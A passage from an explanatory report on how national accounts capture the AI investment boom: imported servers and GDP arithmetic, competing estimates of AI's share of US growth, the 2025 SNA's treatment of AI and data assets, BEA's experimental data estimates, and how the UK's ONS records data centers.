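| The company's own US data center buildings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data centers abroad | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery warehouses | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Land | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| US data center built and owned by the developer | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 5 |

If the company had built the leased data center itself, its capital spending would have been $23 billion, but US investment would have been the same.

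Census Bureau figures and company reports also differ in timing. The Bureau counts construction as builders do the work, whereas companies generally report purchases when they pay for them. A company may receive a large order of servers in one quarter and pay for it in another.

Growth in capital spending is also an uncertain guide, because companies are changing how they finance data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft describes Hyperion, a Meta project costing around $30 billion. Meta first owned all of it, then sold 80% of the equity to outside investors. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will exceed their cash from operations for the first time, which would give them more reason to seek outside financing. If they lease more of their data centers, their reported spending could level off while construction continues to grow.

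## Imported servers and estimates of AI's share of US growth

Economists' estimates of AI's share of recent US growth range from nearly all to almost none, and the Harvard economist Jason Furman has produced figures near both ends. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his September 2025 calculation that technology investment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. Thirteen months later, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated that the data center boom had made GDP only about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise have been.

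The 92% is the arithmetic share of measured growth that comes from certain kinds of spending, while the 0.3% comes from comparing the actual economy with a simulated one that had no boom. Neither figure covers what the finished data centers will produce. The treatment of imports also matters a great deal, because most of the money goes to equipment made abroad.

### What an imported server does to GDP

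Suppose a US company buys a server for $100, of which $80 pays for imported content and $20 for work done in the United States, such as final assembly and delivery. Investment rises by $100, statisticians subtract the $80 of imports, and GDP rises by $20.

Imports don't lower GDP in themselves. Statisticians subtract them only because GDP is the sum of domestic production, as the economist Menzie Chinn notes in Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026).

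Commentators often count the imports subtracted from GDP but overlook the investment or inventories that include the same equipment. The Kommersant article *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) says in its headline that imports of AI equipment reduced US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and puts the loss at about 1.5 percentage points. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* makes the same mistake about the second quarter. Without those imports, investment or inventories would have been lower by the same amount, and GDP would not have been any higher.

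BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) correctly calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP", but also says that growth that quarter "primarily reflected a decrease in imports" and higher consumer spending. A reader could easily but wrongly conclude that Americans produced more because they imported less. The release also reports a fall in investment, part of which probably reflected the same drop in imported goods.

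An import can hold down GDP if it replaces something a domestic firm would have made. If the company had chosen the imported server over one built entirely in the United States, GDP would have been $80 lower as a result. Such substitution is probably uncommon for AI hardware because, as Chinn points out in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), there are few domestic substitutes.

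Timing also complicates quarterly estimates of AI's contribution, because the $80 of imported content can arrive a quarter before the company installs the finished server.

| Entry | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | −$80 | $0 |
| Change in inventories | +$80 | −$80 |
| Fixed investment | $0 | +$100 |
| GDP | $0 | +$20 |

GDP is correct in both quarters. But an economist who subtracts imports from fixed investment and leaves out inventories gets −$80 for the first quarter and +$100 for the second. The errors cancel out over the two quarters, so averages are more reliable than figures for a single quarter.

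### How much of the equipment comes from abroad

About 90% of the equipment that US high-technology sectors buy comes from abroad, according to Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a note by Federal Reserve staff. They measure the share in two ways:

gross import share = imports ÷ investment

net import share = (imports − exports) ÷ investment

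The chart description in the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026) puts gross imports at almost 100% of high-tech investment and net imports at 60%, compared with about 70% and 30% before 2019. So $100 of high-tech investment adds almost nothing to GDP on the gross measure, but $40 on the net measure.

Which measure is better depends on what the United States exports. If American firms import chips and re-export them inside other machines, those chips were never part of US investment, and economists should not subtract them from it. But if the exports are other kinds of American-made machines, they are irrelevant to where data centers get their servers, and the gross share is more accurate.

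The import figures are also somewhat uncertain. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, so part of the price of a server from Taiwan or Mexico pays for American work. Suppose this part is $30 of the $80. GDP rises by $50 if BEA records it as an export of services, but by only $20 if BEA misses it. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that such income may not be fully recorded, in which case official GDP understates the boom's contribution.

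### Why Furman's first figure was so high

Furman calculated that without BEA's categories for information processing equipment and software, which together made up only 4% of GDP, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. It actually shrank at a rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, which averages 1.6%, so the two categories contributed about 1.5 percentage points.

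Furman did not subtract imports, so the 92% figure compares spending that includes foreign production with growth that excludes it. S&P Global avoided this mismatch and obtained a similar figure, attributing 80% of the growth in final private domestic demand in the same half-year to data centers and related high-tech spending. That measure of demand leaves out inventories, government and trade, so it includes imported servers, as the spending does. However, it measures what Americans bought, much of which was produced abroad.

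Weak growth also made the share look large. Had GDP grown at 3.2% instead of 1.6%, the same 1.5 points would have been 47% of growth. Positive shares of growth can also total more than 100%, because other components are negative. Carpinelli and colleagues report that consumer spending added 0.4 points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.7 in the second, which averaged about two-thirds of growth for the half-year. Added to Furman's 92%, that is well over 100%.

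The categories are also much broader than AI, and Furman's calculation counts all of their growth, including whatever would have happened without AI.

Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other sectors. In "very rough terms", he thought this might have made up for about half of the boom's contribution. Growth would then have been weak, at a little under 1%, but well above 0.1%. Many people who repeated the 92% figure left out this caveat.

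### Contributions after subtracting imports

In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues used the same BEA categories but subtracted imports of technology products. Imports of computers and peripherals had risen at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025. Subtracting imports reduced technology investment's contribution to growth in that quarter from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution net of imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimated that technology investment accounted for around 20% of growth on average, although their rounded figures imply about 15%. Consumer spending contributed more than technology investment in every quarter.

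Soto and colleagues made a different selection in their July 2026 note. They added up business investment in software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. Apart from a small correction for compounding, they calculated each category's contribution like this:

contribution to annualized growth = 4 × share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth over the quarter

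If spending on computers is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, for example, it contributes 0.4 percentage points.

They then subtracted net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. BEA's tables don't show how many imported computers go to businesses and how many to households, so Soto and colleagues scaled imports down by a weight:

weight = imports of capital goods ÷ (imports of capital goods + imports of consumer goods)

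With $900 billion of capital goods and $600 billion of consumer goods, the weight would be 0.6, and the method would subtract 60% of computer imports. It treats exports the same way. But consumer goods include clothes and furniture, which are unrelated to the market for computers. During a boom in servers, businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than this weight implies. If so, the method subtracts too little and overstates AI's contribution.

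According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI investment contributed about 0.73 points of 2.1% growth, and net imports subtracted 0.45.

The 0.73-point contribution is almost certainly the figure after subtracting imports. The method in the note's appendix includes net exports in the total, and Axios reports that the contribution would have been larger without the imported parts. Before subtracting imports, it would have been about 1.18 points, or 56% of growth instead of 35%.

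The jump from 0.14 to 0.73 points probably overstates the acceleration, because investment before subtracting imports rose by much less in proportion. Some of the change may reflect equipment that arrived in one quarter and went into use in the next. The two quarters average about 0.4 points, close to the average that Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply for the first nine months of 2025.

Soto and colleagues subtract only imported computer hardware, although data centers also need imported transformers and cooling systems. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the economist Michael Waugh used a language model to sort more than 18,000 traded products by their relevance to AI. Axios reports that AI-related goods were 23% of all US imports in 2025, and that computer hardware was only about half of them. The rest includes networking gear. Soto and colleagues can reasonably ignore it because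 they also leave communication equipment out of investment, but they count data center buildings and power facilities as if everything in them were made in the US.

AI's contribution was even smaller in Chinn's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Chinn used BEA's second release of the quarter's data to compare investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. Both had been revised up, and their contributions were about equal in size. Since investment is added to GDP and imports are subtracted, the net contribution was roughly zero.

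This probably understates what the boom added. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic. It also subtracts imported chips that went into cars or into storage, though Chinn's investment figure doesn't include the stored chips. Stockpiling may have been substantial that quarter. Kommersant links the rise in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due to take effect on December 4, and James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories made the big difference from the previous quarter.

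### The economy with and without the boom

Even a perfect measure of AI's arithmetic contribution to growth would not show how the economy would have done without AI. Some of the electricians who wired data centers would have found other work, so part of the growth attributed to AI would have happened anyway. But those electricians also spend their wages, and investors who have gained from AI stocks spend more. The national accounts record that spending as ordinary consumption, so adding up AI-related categories leaves it out.

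To estimate the whole effect, Furman used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Furman first measured how far spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that imports made up 75% of this excess, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communication equipment and about 10% for construction. Furman then used the model to calculate how the economy would differ without the extra spending.

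GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3% higher with the boom than without it, and the unemployment rate was about 0.1 percentage points lower. Taking one-fourth of 1.3% gives nearly the same GDP effect, 0.33%, so the model's other effects, such as workers' extra spending and higher interest rates, must roughly cancel out.

Adding the stock market raises the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 points. Half of the boom's effect on GDP therefore comes through share prices, although how much of their rise AI caused is debatable.

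Furman's 0.3% is a difference in the level of GDP after about two years, or roughly 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. This is less than half the 0.4 points suggested by the estimates that subtract imports. Much of the gap is probably because Furman leaves out software, which is largely domestic, and counts only spending above the trend. Carpinelli, Soto and their colleagues also count ordinary growth in software and computers.

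The different methods are easier to compare side by side.

| Source | Period | Spending counted | Treatment of imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, reporting Furman's 2025 figure | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Technology imports subtracted | About 20% of growth |
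| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power facilities and computers | Part of net computer imports subtracted | 0.73 points of 2.1% growth |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Computers and semiconductors subtracted | About zero |
| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Computers, communication equipment and data centers, above trend | 75% assumed imported | GDP 0.3% higher |

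Furman calls the model "not the definitive truth", and other approaches could give different answers. Klein estimated that GDP was 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if the same three kinds of spending had followed their earlier trend. The boom was much smaller then, so Klein's figure implies a larger effect per dollar than Furman's.

Some evidence suggests that AI has crowded out other investment. Furman reports that private investment excluding computers, communication equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Higher interest rates could explain part of this decline. Factory construction also fell by 22% over the past year, but there may be many reasons for that besides AI.

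The simulations also show why a large boom can stop contributing to growth without ending. If the extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, the level Furman expects by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028 than without the boom. The effect would build a little further and then level off. After that, GDP would stay higher but would not grow any faster unless companies kept increasing their spending.

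### What finished data centers could add

These estimates all cover spending on the AI boom or the wealth that comes with it. Furman's simulation excludes any productivity gains from AI. Finished data centers also produce computing services, which Carpinelli and colleagues expect to add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

The estimated cost of installing a rack of AI servers is $4.5 million. The rack itself, with 72 Nvidia AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, accounts for $3 million. Electrical systems add $0.53 million, cooling $0.38 million, the building $0.24 million, land $0.12 million and other items $0.24 million. The estimated rent of $6.6 million or more a year is based on prices that three cloud companies listed in October 2025, which ranged from $756 to $1,152 an hour.

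At the lowest of these prices, the rack would pay for itself in a little over eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues say about a year, to allow for idle time, broken chips, overheads and discounts on long contracts. The owner could collect 29% less than the lowest list price and still recover the investment within a year.

The same figures suggest that a rack's services could add far more to GDP than its installation. If 90% of the $3 million rack comes from abroad and the rest of the project is domestic, installing it adds about $1.7 million to GDP, excluding land, which doesn't count as investment. A year's rent of $6.6 million would add almost four times as much if households, governments and foreign customers bought all of the computing. If they bought only a quarter of it and American companies used the rest as an input without increasing their own sales, the rent would add about as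 much as the installation.

Because nobody knows how sales divide between these buyers, Carpinelli and colleagues look for signs of the extra output in industry data. They add up the contributions of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design to GDP growth. The total is 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This method needs no correction for imports, because an industry's value added includes only domestic production.

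It is weak evidence about AI, though. More than half of the second-quarter contribution came from computer systems design, an industry that also does a lot of ordinary programming. These industries' contribution can also grow without GDP growing, if they sell more to American businesses whose own sales stay the same.

Exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, are a clearer test because sales to foreigners always add to GDP. They ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% from a year earlier. The increase, about $8 billion, was less than 0.03% of GDP. Over the same period, the three largest cloud businesses had revenue of around $350 billion a year, growing by well over 20%, but this includes sales from data centers abroad and services unrelated to AI. For data centers to add as much to GDP as Carpinelli and colleagues expect, exports would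 have to grow much faster, or American households and governments would have to buy most of the new computing.

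## The 2025 international standard: AI and data as assets

Official figures have no line for AI partly because national agencies take their main categories from the System of National Accounts (SNA), and the 2008 SNA does not mention AI. The 2025 SNA adds an item for AI and also makes data an asset. The AI item would make AI easier to see in the accounts without changing GDP. Recognizing data would raise US GDP by nearly 3%, but most of that increase would come from ordinary business records.

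### Databases without the data

The 2008 SNA counts computer software and databases as fixed assets. It defines a database as files of data organized so that people can find and use the data efficiently. But it does not define data, as Eurostat (2022) pointed out, and recognizes data only as part of a database.

Suppose a delivery company spends $8 million recording the position of every loading dock in the country and $2 million arranging the records in a database. Under the 2008 SNA, only the $2 million counts as investment. If the company had bought the same database from another firm for $10 million and used it for several years, the whole $10 million would have counted.

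The 2025 SNA removes this inconsistency by counting the information too. A late draft of its chapter on digitalization, the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, defines data as information produced by observing the world and recording, organizing and storing the results digitally. The information must also bring an economic benefit when used in production. As with other fixed assets, only data used for more than a year should count. This rules out much of the data that websites collect to target advertisements, because it goes out of date quickly.

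### How AI became a kind of software

The organizations behind the standard prepared guidance notes on difficult subjects before they drafted the 2025 edition. In the note on AI, *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts classified AI as an intellectual property product because it comes from research and development and its developers can sell it or use it themselves. But the 2008 SNA describes these products as knowledge, which the working group thought too narrow for systems that perform tasks, so it proposed adding AI systems to the definition.

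Intellectual property products already included R&D, software and databases, mineral exploration, artistic originals and a class for everything else. The working group chose to put AI under software because AI consists of computer programs, which businesses buy, write and build into machines much as they do other programs. The existing rules for valuing and licensing software could then apply to AI.

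The working group saw a case for including hardware in the AI category but decided against it for practical reasons. A self-driving tractor therefore counts entirely as equipment, including its AI program. AI chips and servers also count as equipment, so even a perfectly measured AI category would leave out about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI data center.

The working group saw less need for a separate AI industry because it considered AI a new product line for existing software firms. This reasoning is less convincing now that some large companies do little except develop AI models.

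The working group defined AI as a computer program operating a system "capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction" that emulates these human abilities. After a consultation, "emulating" became "simulating", the word used in IMF slides that Erich Strassner presented in November 2024. The definition is broad, and the working group's examples include the programs that recommend videos on Netflix and choose investments for savers. The AI line in a country's accounts could therefore be large even if no one there develops chatbots.

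The 2025 SNA renames the software class "Computer software, including artificial intelligence systems". Within this class, AI is an "of which" item, meaning a part of software that countries may show separately, rather than a new asset. The 2024 *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* lists it this way and gives AI no code of its own. The draft chapter treats AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report it separately. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, respondents to the last consultation on that chapter raised no substantive issue about whether it reflected the agreed recommendations.

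| Item | 2008 SNA | 2025 SNA | Direct effect of the change on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI program used for several years | Software | Software, with an optional AI line | None |
| Structure of a database | Databases | Data and databases | None |
| Long-lived data produced for own use | Not an asset | Data and databases | Increase |
| Machine with built-in AI | Equipment | Equipment | None |

Since the AI line is optional, a country can follow the standard without publishing a figure for AI. Producing one will also be difficult. The UN Statistics Division reported that respondents to the consultation on the guidance note doubted that countries could find the data to separate software, AI, data and databases. The working group said that business surveys would need new questions. In the United States, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has asked the Census Bureau to add an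 item on AI spending to its annual business survey.

### Training data and learning

Developers often create data specifically to train an AI program. If they sell the program, they will try to set a price that covers the cost of the data, so there is a case for including that cost in the value of programs they make for their own use. But data is now an asset as well, so including the cost in both assets would count it twice. The working group therefore recommended recording the cost only under data. The draft chapter allows an exception for a database that a developer builds solely to produce one AI program and cannot use again.

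The imaginary lab that spent $100 million developing a model might have spent $15 million of it on people to write and grade sample answers. Statisticians should record $15 million of data and an $85 million AI program if the lab can reuse the answers for later models, but they may record a $100 million AI program if it can't. Total investment is the same, but the amount recorded for AI differs by $15 million because of a judgment that an outside statistician would find hard to make.

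Running costs are simpler to classify. An autonomous tractor needs a constant supply of weather and position data, and the working group treats payments for these data services as intermediate consumption.

The draft chapter also notes that some AI programs improve as people use them. It does not count this learning as new investment, because the cost is probably small, but suggests that statisticians assume a long service life for AI programs. That may suit a program that learns a factory's routines, but it seems wrong for the leading chatbot models, which competitors' products can make obsolete within a year or two. Assuming too long a life would understate depreciation and overstate net domestic product.

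### Why data raises GDP and an AI line does not

Suppose a retailer pays its staff $10 million a year to record customer data that it will use for several years. Under the 2008 SNA, this spending is only a cost of running its shops. Under the 2025 SNA, the retailer also produces a $10 million asset each year, which raises its output, its value added and GDP by that amount. As with in-house software, the whole increase appears as gross operating surplus.

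The calculation is different for government, because its output already includes its costs. If a tax office pays staff $10 million to record data, that pay is already in GDP. Recognizing the data as an asset adds only its depreciation, which starts small and approaches $10 million a year if the office keeps spending at the same rate.

AI programs that last more than a year already count as software. If a country has $400 billion of software investment and its statisticians find that $60 billion of it is AI, they can show the $60 billion on its own line. Total software investment is still $400 billion, and GDP doesn't change. GDP would rise only if the statisticians found AI investment they had previously missed.

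A separate rule on licences could have more effect. The draft chapter says that one-year software licences that renew automatically should, for practical reasons, count as assets. ONS now treats licences of a year or less as intermediate consumption. If agencies applied the draft rule to annual AI subscriptions that come with a software licence, some business spending on AI would count as investment, and GDP would rise.

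### BEA's estimate of data assets

BEA has tested the new treatment of data. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) estimates how much US businesses and governments invested in data and databases for their own use from 1997 to 2024. The estimates are experimental, and BEA has not added them to official GDP.

The estimates leave out data that organizations produce for R&D, mineral exploration or entertainment, because other asset classes cover it. They also leave out the analysis of data. Records that arise as a by-product of other work count only if an organization deliberately keeps or arranges them for another purpose. Payroll records, for example, can become an asset if a company also uses them to redesign its pay scales.

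Most of this data is never sold, so Santiago Calderón valued it by adding up the costs of producing it. For each industry and year, the calculation is:

investment in data = cost factor × sum over occupations of (share of time spent on data × average pay × number of employees)

Santiago Calderón first used descriptions of occupations to choose those likely to produce long-lasting data. To estimate the share of time each occupation spends producing such data, Santiago Calderón sampled online job advertisements and counted how many listed relevant skills, such as database management. The shares are 10% for software developers, 30% for accountants, 40% for data scientists, 60% for construction inspectors and 90% for data entry keyers. Santiago Calderón set shares below 10% to zero.

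The cost factor accounts for everything except labor, such as computers, electricity and purchased services. It is the ratio of output to labor costs in two industries, data processing and computer programming, averaged over ten years. If an industry has 1,000 accountants who cost $100,000 each, 30% of their time costs $30 million. With a cost factor of 2, they add $60 million to the industry's investment in data.

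To measure real investment, BEA also needs a price index for a product that has no market price. Santiago Calderón built one by taking the growth in the costs of labor and other inputs and subtracting productivity growth in the same two industries. If these costs rise by 4% and productivity by 1%, the price of data rises by about 3%. Over the whole period, the index rose by 25%.

Santiago Calderón assumed that data loses a third of its remaining value each year, the rate BEA uses for software with an average life of five years. At that rate, data that cost $9 million would be worth $6 million after one year and about $2.7 million after three.

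Measured this way, investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, or about 3% of GDP. In real terms it grew 4.5% a year. The stock of data assets was worth $1,966 billion in 2024. Private investment in data was of the same order of magnitude as private investment in software or R&D.

If BEA adopted these estimates, net domestic product would rise much less than GDP. The depreciation of data was 2.54% of GDP in 2024 and would offset most of the new investment.

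The figures contain little information about AI. The occupations that contribute most are in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and office support, where much of the work is record-keeping. Investment in data also grew more slowly than investment in software. Adding data lowers average annual growth in private investment in intellectual property products from 5.85% to 5.61% over 1997–2024.

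### Faster growth and lower productivity growth

GDP grew by an average of 2.14% a year from 2002 to 2024, or 2.21% with data included. Over the 22 years, total growth was about 62% with data and 59% without.

Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, divided this growth among its sources. They used growth accounting, which estimates how much growth comes from additional capital and labor and treats the rest as productivity:

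productivity growth = output growth − growth in inputs, each weighted by its share of costs

The table shows their results for the whole economy. They used a simplified model, so their growth rates differ slightly from Santiago Calderón's.

| Source of annual growth, 2002–2024 | Without data (percentage points) | With data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital | 0.380 | 0.513 |
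| Other capital | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Labor | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Productivity | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Total growth | 2.203 | 2.275 |

The contribution of information technology capital rises by about a third because Samuels and colleagues include data in this group. Data contributes 0.153 points. The contributions of software, computers and communication equipment fall slightly, because some of the income that the old accounts attributed to them is now attributed to data. The overall increase is therefore not evidence that computers did more for the economy than economists had thought.

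Counting data as an asset raises output growth by about 0.07 percentage points but lowers measured productivity growth, because it raises the contribution of inputs by more, about 0.10 points. Businesses were already using a growing stock of data, but the old accounts did not count it as an input, so the growth it contributed was measured as productivity growth.

Results differ by industry. Measured productivity growth fell in computer systems design, for example, but rose in education and legal services, where output of data grew faster than the inputs that Samuels and colleagues added or adjusted. Counting data as an asset shifts the baseline for measured productivity without changing what anyone produced, so economists who look for the effects of AI in productivity statistics will need to check whether a series includes data.

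### How far to trust the estimates

Cost can be as poor a guide to the value of data as to that of an AI model. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) infers how much data firms have from how well they forecast their own revenue, and puts its total value at about 1.5% of GDP. BEA estimates the stock of data assets at nearly 7% of GDP. The gap suggests that estimates depend heavily on the method, but it does not prove that BEA's figure is too high, because forecasting is only one use of data.

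BEA has few alternatives because it rarely has a sale price to work with. There is also some reason to expect cost and value to be similar on average, since businesses are unlikely to keep spending more on data than they expect to gain from it. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026), which uses a similar method, adds that over long periods or large parts of the economy, gains on some data should offset losses on other data. This argument is weaker during an investment boom, when many companies may make the same mistake, and for governments, which have no competitors and often collect data for reasons other than money.

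AI could make cost a worse measure of data's value. If a company uses AI to record in an hour what used to take a clerk a week, its measured investment falls, although the data is just as useful. The UK government acknowledges this problem. BEA's price index should correct for some of it, because rising productivity lowers the index and so raises real investment. But the index uses a five-year average of productivity growth in only two industries, so it would respond slowly to a sudden improvement and miss improvements elsewhere.

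The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed shares of time. If every share were a tenth too high, BEA's figure for 2024 would be about $80 billion too high. Job advertisements measure these shares indirectly, since an employer that asks for database skills may need them for only an hour a week. Santiago Calderón also used the same shares for every year, so an accountant counts as spending 30% of the time on data in both 1997 and 2024. The estimates can show that the country has more data scientists, but not that accountants record more data than they used to.

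The UK report provides some evidence that the total is reliable. It uses two sets of time shares, one from earlier research and one from a business survey in 2022–23. Programmers spend 10% of their time on data in the first set and 42% in the second, while the shares for typists are 80% and 28%. Yet the two totals for 2024 differ by only about 6%, because errors in different occupations partly cancel out. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since both totals include the same large sums for R&D and purchased software. It also doesn't show that the estimates for individual occupations are reliable.

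BEA could also count the same pay twice, because a data scientist may do research, write software and build a database in the same week. To avoid this, BEA reduces the time shares. If workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time on data and 20% of them mainly do R&D, BEA lowers the share to 32%, or 40% × (1 − 20%). It makes a similar reduction for software. These corrections probably remove most of the overlap. But the R&D correction assumes that researchers spend as much time on data as their colleagues do. If they spend more, BEA still counts some of their work twice.

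### Why the UK figure is so much larger

The UK government estimates that the country invested £287–303 billion in data in 2024, or 11–12% of gross value added (a measure close to GDP). BEA's estimate is about 3% of GDP.

Most of the difference comes from the definition. The UK total includes all R&D, purchased software, mineral exploration, and artistic originals such as films, most of which BEA would not count as data. It also includes the time staff spend analyzing data, which the 2025 SNA excludes from data assets.

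Much of the UK total is already in GDP, so adopting the 2025 SNA would not raise British GDP by 11%. The report's public-sector figures give some idea of the overlap. Public investment in data is put at £47–48 billion, or £31–32 billion without the intellectual property products already in the national accounts. The lower figure still includes data analysis.

The two estimates are not fully independent either, because the UK government used factors based on American data to convert pay into total costs. It says future reports should use factors based on British data.

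### When agencies will adopt the standard

The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the *System of National Accounts 2025* without a vote on June 10, 2025. The UN aims for national agencies to implement it in 2029–2030, according to Santiago Calderón. EU countries will also have to wait for changes to the EU's own rules.

Some agencies have already begun estimating the value of data assets. Statistics Canada has worked on estimates since 2019 and has refined its method, according to the ISI World Statistics Congress' *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025). BEA published its estimates partly to get comments on the method, and plans to extend them to years before 1997. It needs historical estimates because counting data as an asset only from 2029 onward would make US GDP appear to jump by nearly 3% in a single year.

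The treatment of government data may take longer to settle. The IMF plans a research project on how to distinguish government data assets from other administrative records, identify their economic owner, and separate new investment from maintenance. The answers could noticeably change the US estimates, in which government is one of the largest investors in data.

Separate figures for AI could take even longer, because agencies would need new survey questions to distinguish AI from other software. They can estimate data assets from employment and pay statistics they already collect.

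## UK data centers and the planned UK account for AI

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has started to design an AI account, but it has less data to work with than BEA. US statistics have a separate line for data center construction, whereas ONS cannot separate data center investment or output from the rest of the economy. The spending is included in the UK accounts, but it is spread over at least five types of asset and several industries.

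### One data center in the UK accounts

Suppose a property company buys a site outside London and builds a data center on it. A cloud company rents the space and installs its own servers. The table shows how the ONS categories apply to this project.

| Item | Who pays | Amount | Where ONS would record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Property company | £20 million | Not fixed investment |
| Legal fees for the purchase | Property company | £1 million | Costs of ownership transfer (fixed investment) |
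| Architects, site clearance, building, wiring and ventilation | Property company | £99 million | Other buildings and structures (fixed investment) |
| Back-up generators and power distribution units | Property company | £10 million | Other machinery and equipment (fixed investment) |
| Standalone server racks | Cloud company | £10 million | Other machinery and equipment (fixed investment) |
| Servers, storage and networking equipment | Cloud company | £250 million | ICT equipment (fixed investment) |
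| Software, including AI models | Cloud company | £20 million | Software (fixed investment) |
| Electricity, first year | Property company | £30 million | Intermediate consumption |
| Rent for space and power, first year | Cloud company | £50 million | Intermediate consumption |
| Cloud services, first year | Customers | £150 million | Depends on the customer |

Fixed investment totals £390 million, with £110 million from the property company and £280 million from the cloud company. This total includes the architects' fees only because the project went ahead.

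The builders' work also appears in monthly construction statistics, under "private industrial new work". This category includes factories and warehouses, and ONS cannot say how much of it is data centers. Construction output records work as builders do it, while investment records the owner's payments. If builders do £30 million of work in March and the property company pays in April, construction output rises a quarter before investment does. Construction output also covers only Great Britain, whereas investment covers the whole UK.

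Once the data center is running, the cloud company sells £150 million of services and pays £50 million in rent, so its value added is £100 million if it has no other inputs. The property company's value added is £20 million, the rent it receives minus its electricity bill. Any sales to customers abroad are exports, which ONS could record under intellectual property, computer services or other business services, depending on what the customers buy.

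A bank that builds a data center for its own use sells no services from it, so the center's running costs are costs of banking. The benefit should appear as higher value added in finance, because the bank no longer pays another company for computing.

Later spending follows the same rules as the original project. Replacing the servers counts as investment, but routine repairs are intermediate consumption. ONS depreciates the servers at the rate it uses for all computer hardware, which may be too slow for AI chips because newer ones quickly outperform them.

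### Why ONS cannot pick out data centers

ONS builds its register of businesses from tax and company records and gives each site an industry code. A data center's code is normally 63110, for data processing and hosting. But ONS surveys "reporting units" rather than sites. A reporting unit may cover one site or many, and ONS codes it by its dominant activity.

If the property company mostly owns offices and shops, its dominant activity is real estate. Its £110 million of investment in the data center and its £20 million of value added therefore appear under real estate, even though the site itself has the right code in the register. The cloud company's £280 million appears under 63110 only if hosting is its main business. If it earns more from writing software, the servers appear under computer programming.

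Investment by businesses in 63110 could therefore be higher or lower than investment in data centers, because it leaves out data centers that belong to property companies and banks but includes whatever hosting companies spend on their own offices. Tables by type of asset include the £250 million of servers regardless of who owns them, but combine it with spending on computers for schools, shops and hospitals. Tables that break investment down by industry and asset have both problems.

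New industry codes will not do much to help identify data centers. The UK has replaced its 2007 classification with SIC 2026, but ONS does not plan to use the new version in the national accounts before 2031. ONS says data centers will be no easier to identify even then, because it will still code each reporting unit by its dominant activity. Adding a question about data centers to the survey of capital spending would probably help more than any new code, since a property company could then report the £110 million separately.

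Official sources don't give a regular count of data centers. The government's energy department matched electricity meters to data centers that serve outside customers and found 239 in 2024, up from 221 in 2020. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, puts the 2024 total at 266. Both counts are poor guides to computing capacity. The energy department's count rose by 8% between 2020 and 2024, while data centers' electricity use rose by 41%, to about 2% of electricity consumed from the grid in Great Britain.

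The ONS has no data on planned capital spending, so it cites private forecasts. Oxford Economics expects planned projects to add about 6.2 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, which would more than double current capacity if companies completed them all.

### A wider measure of digital infrastructure

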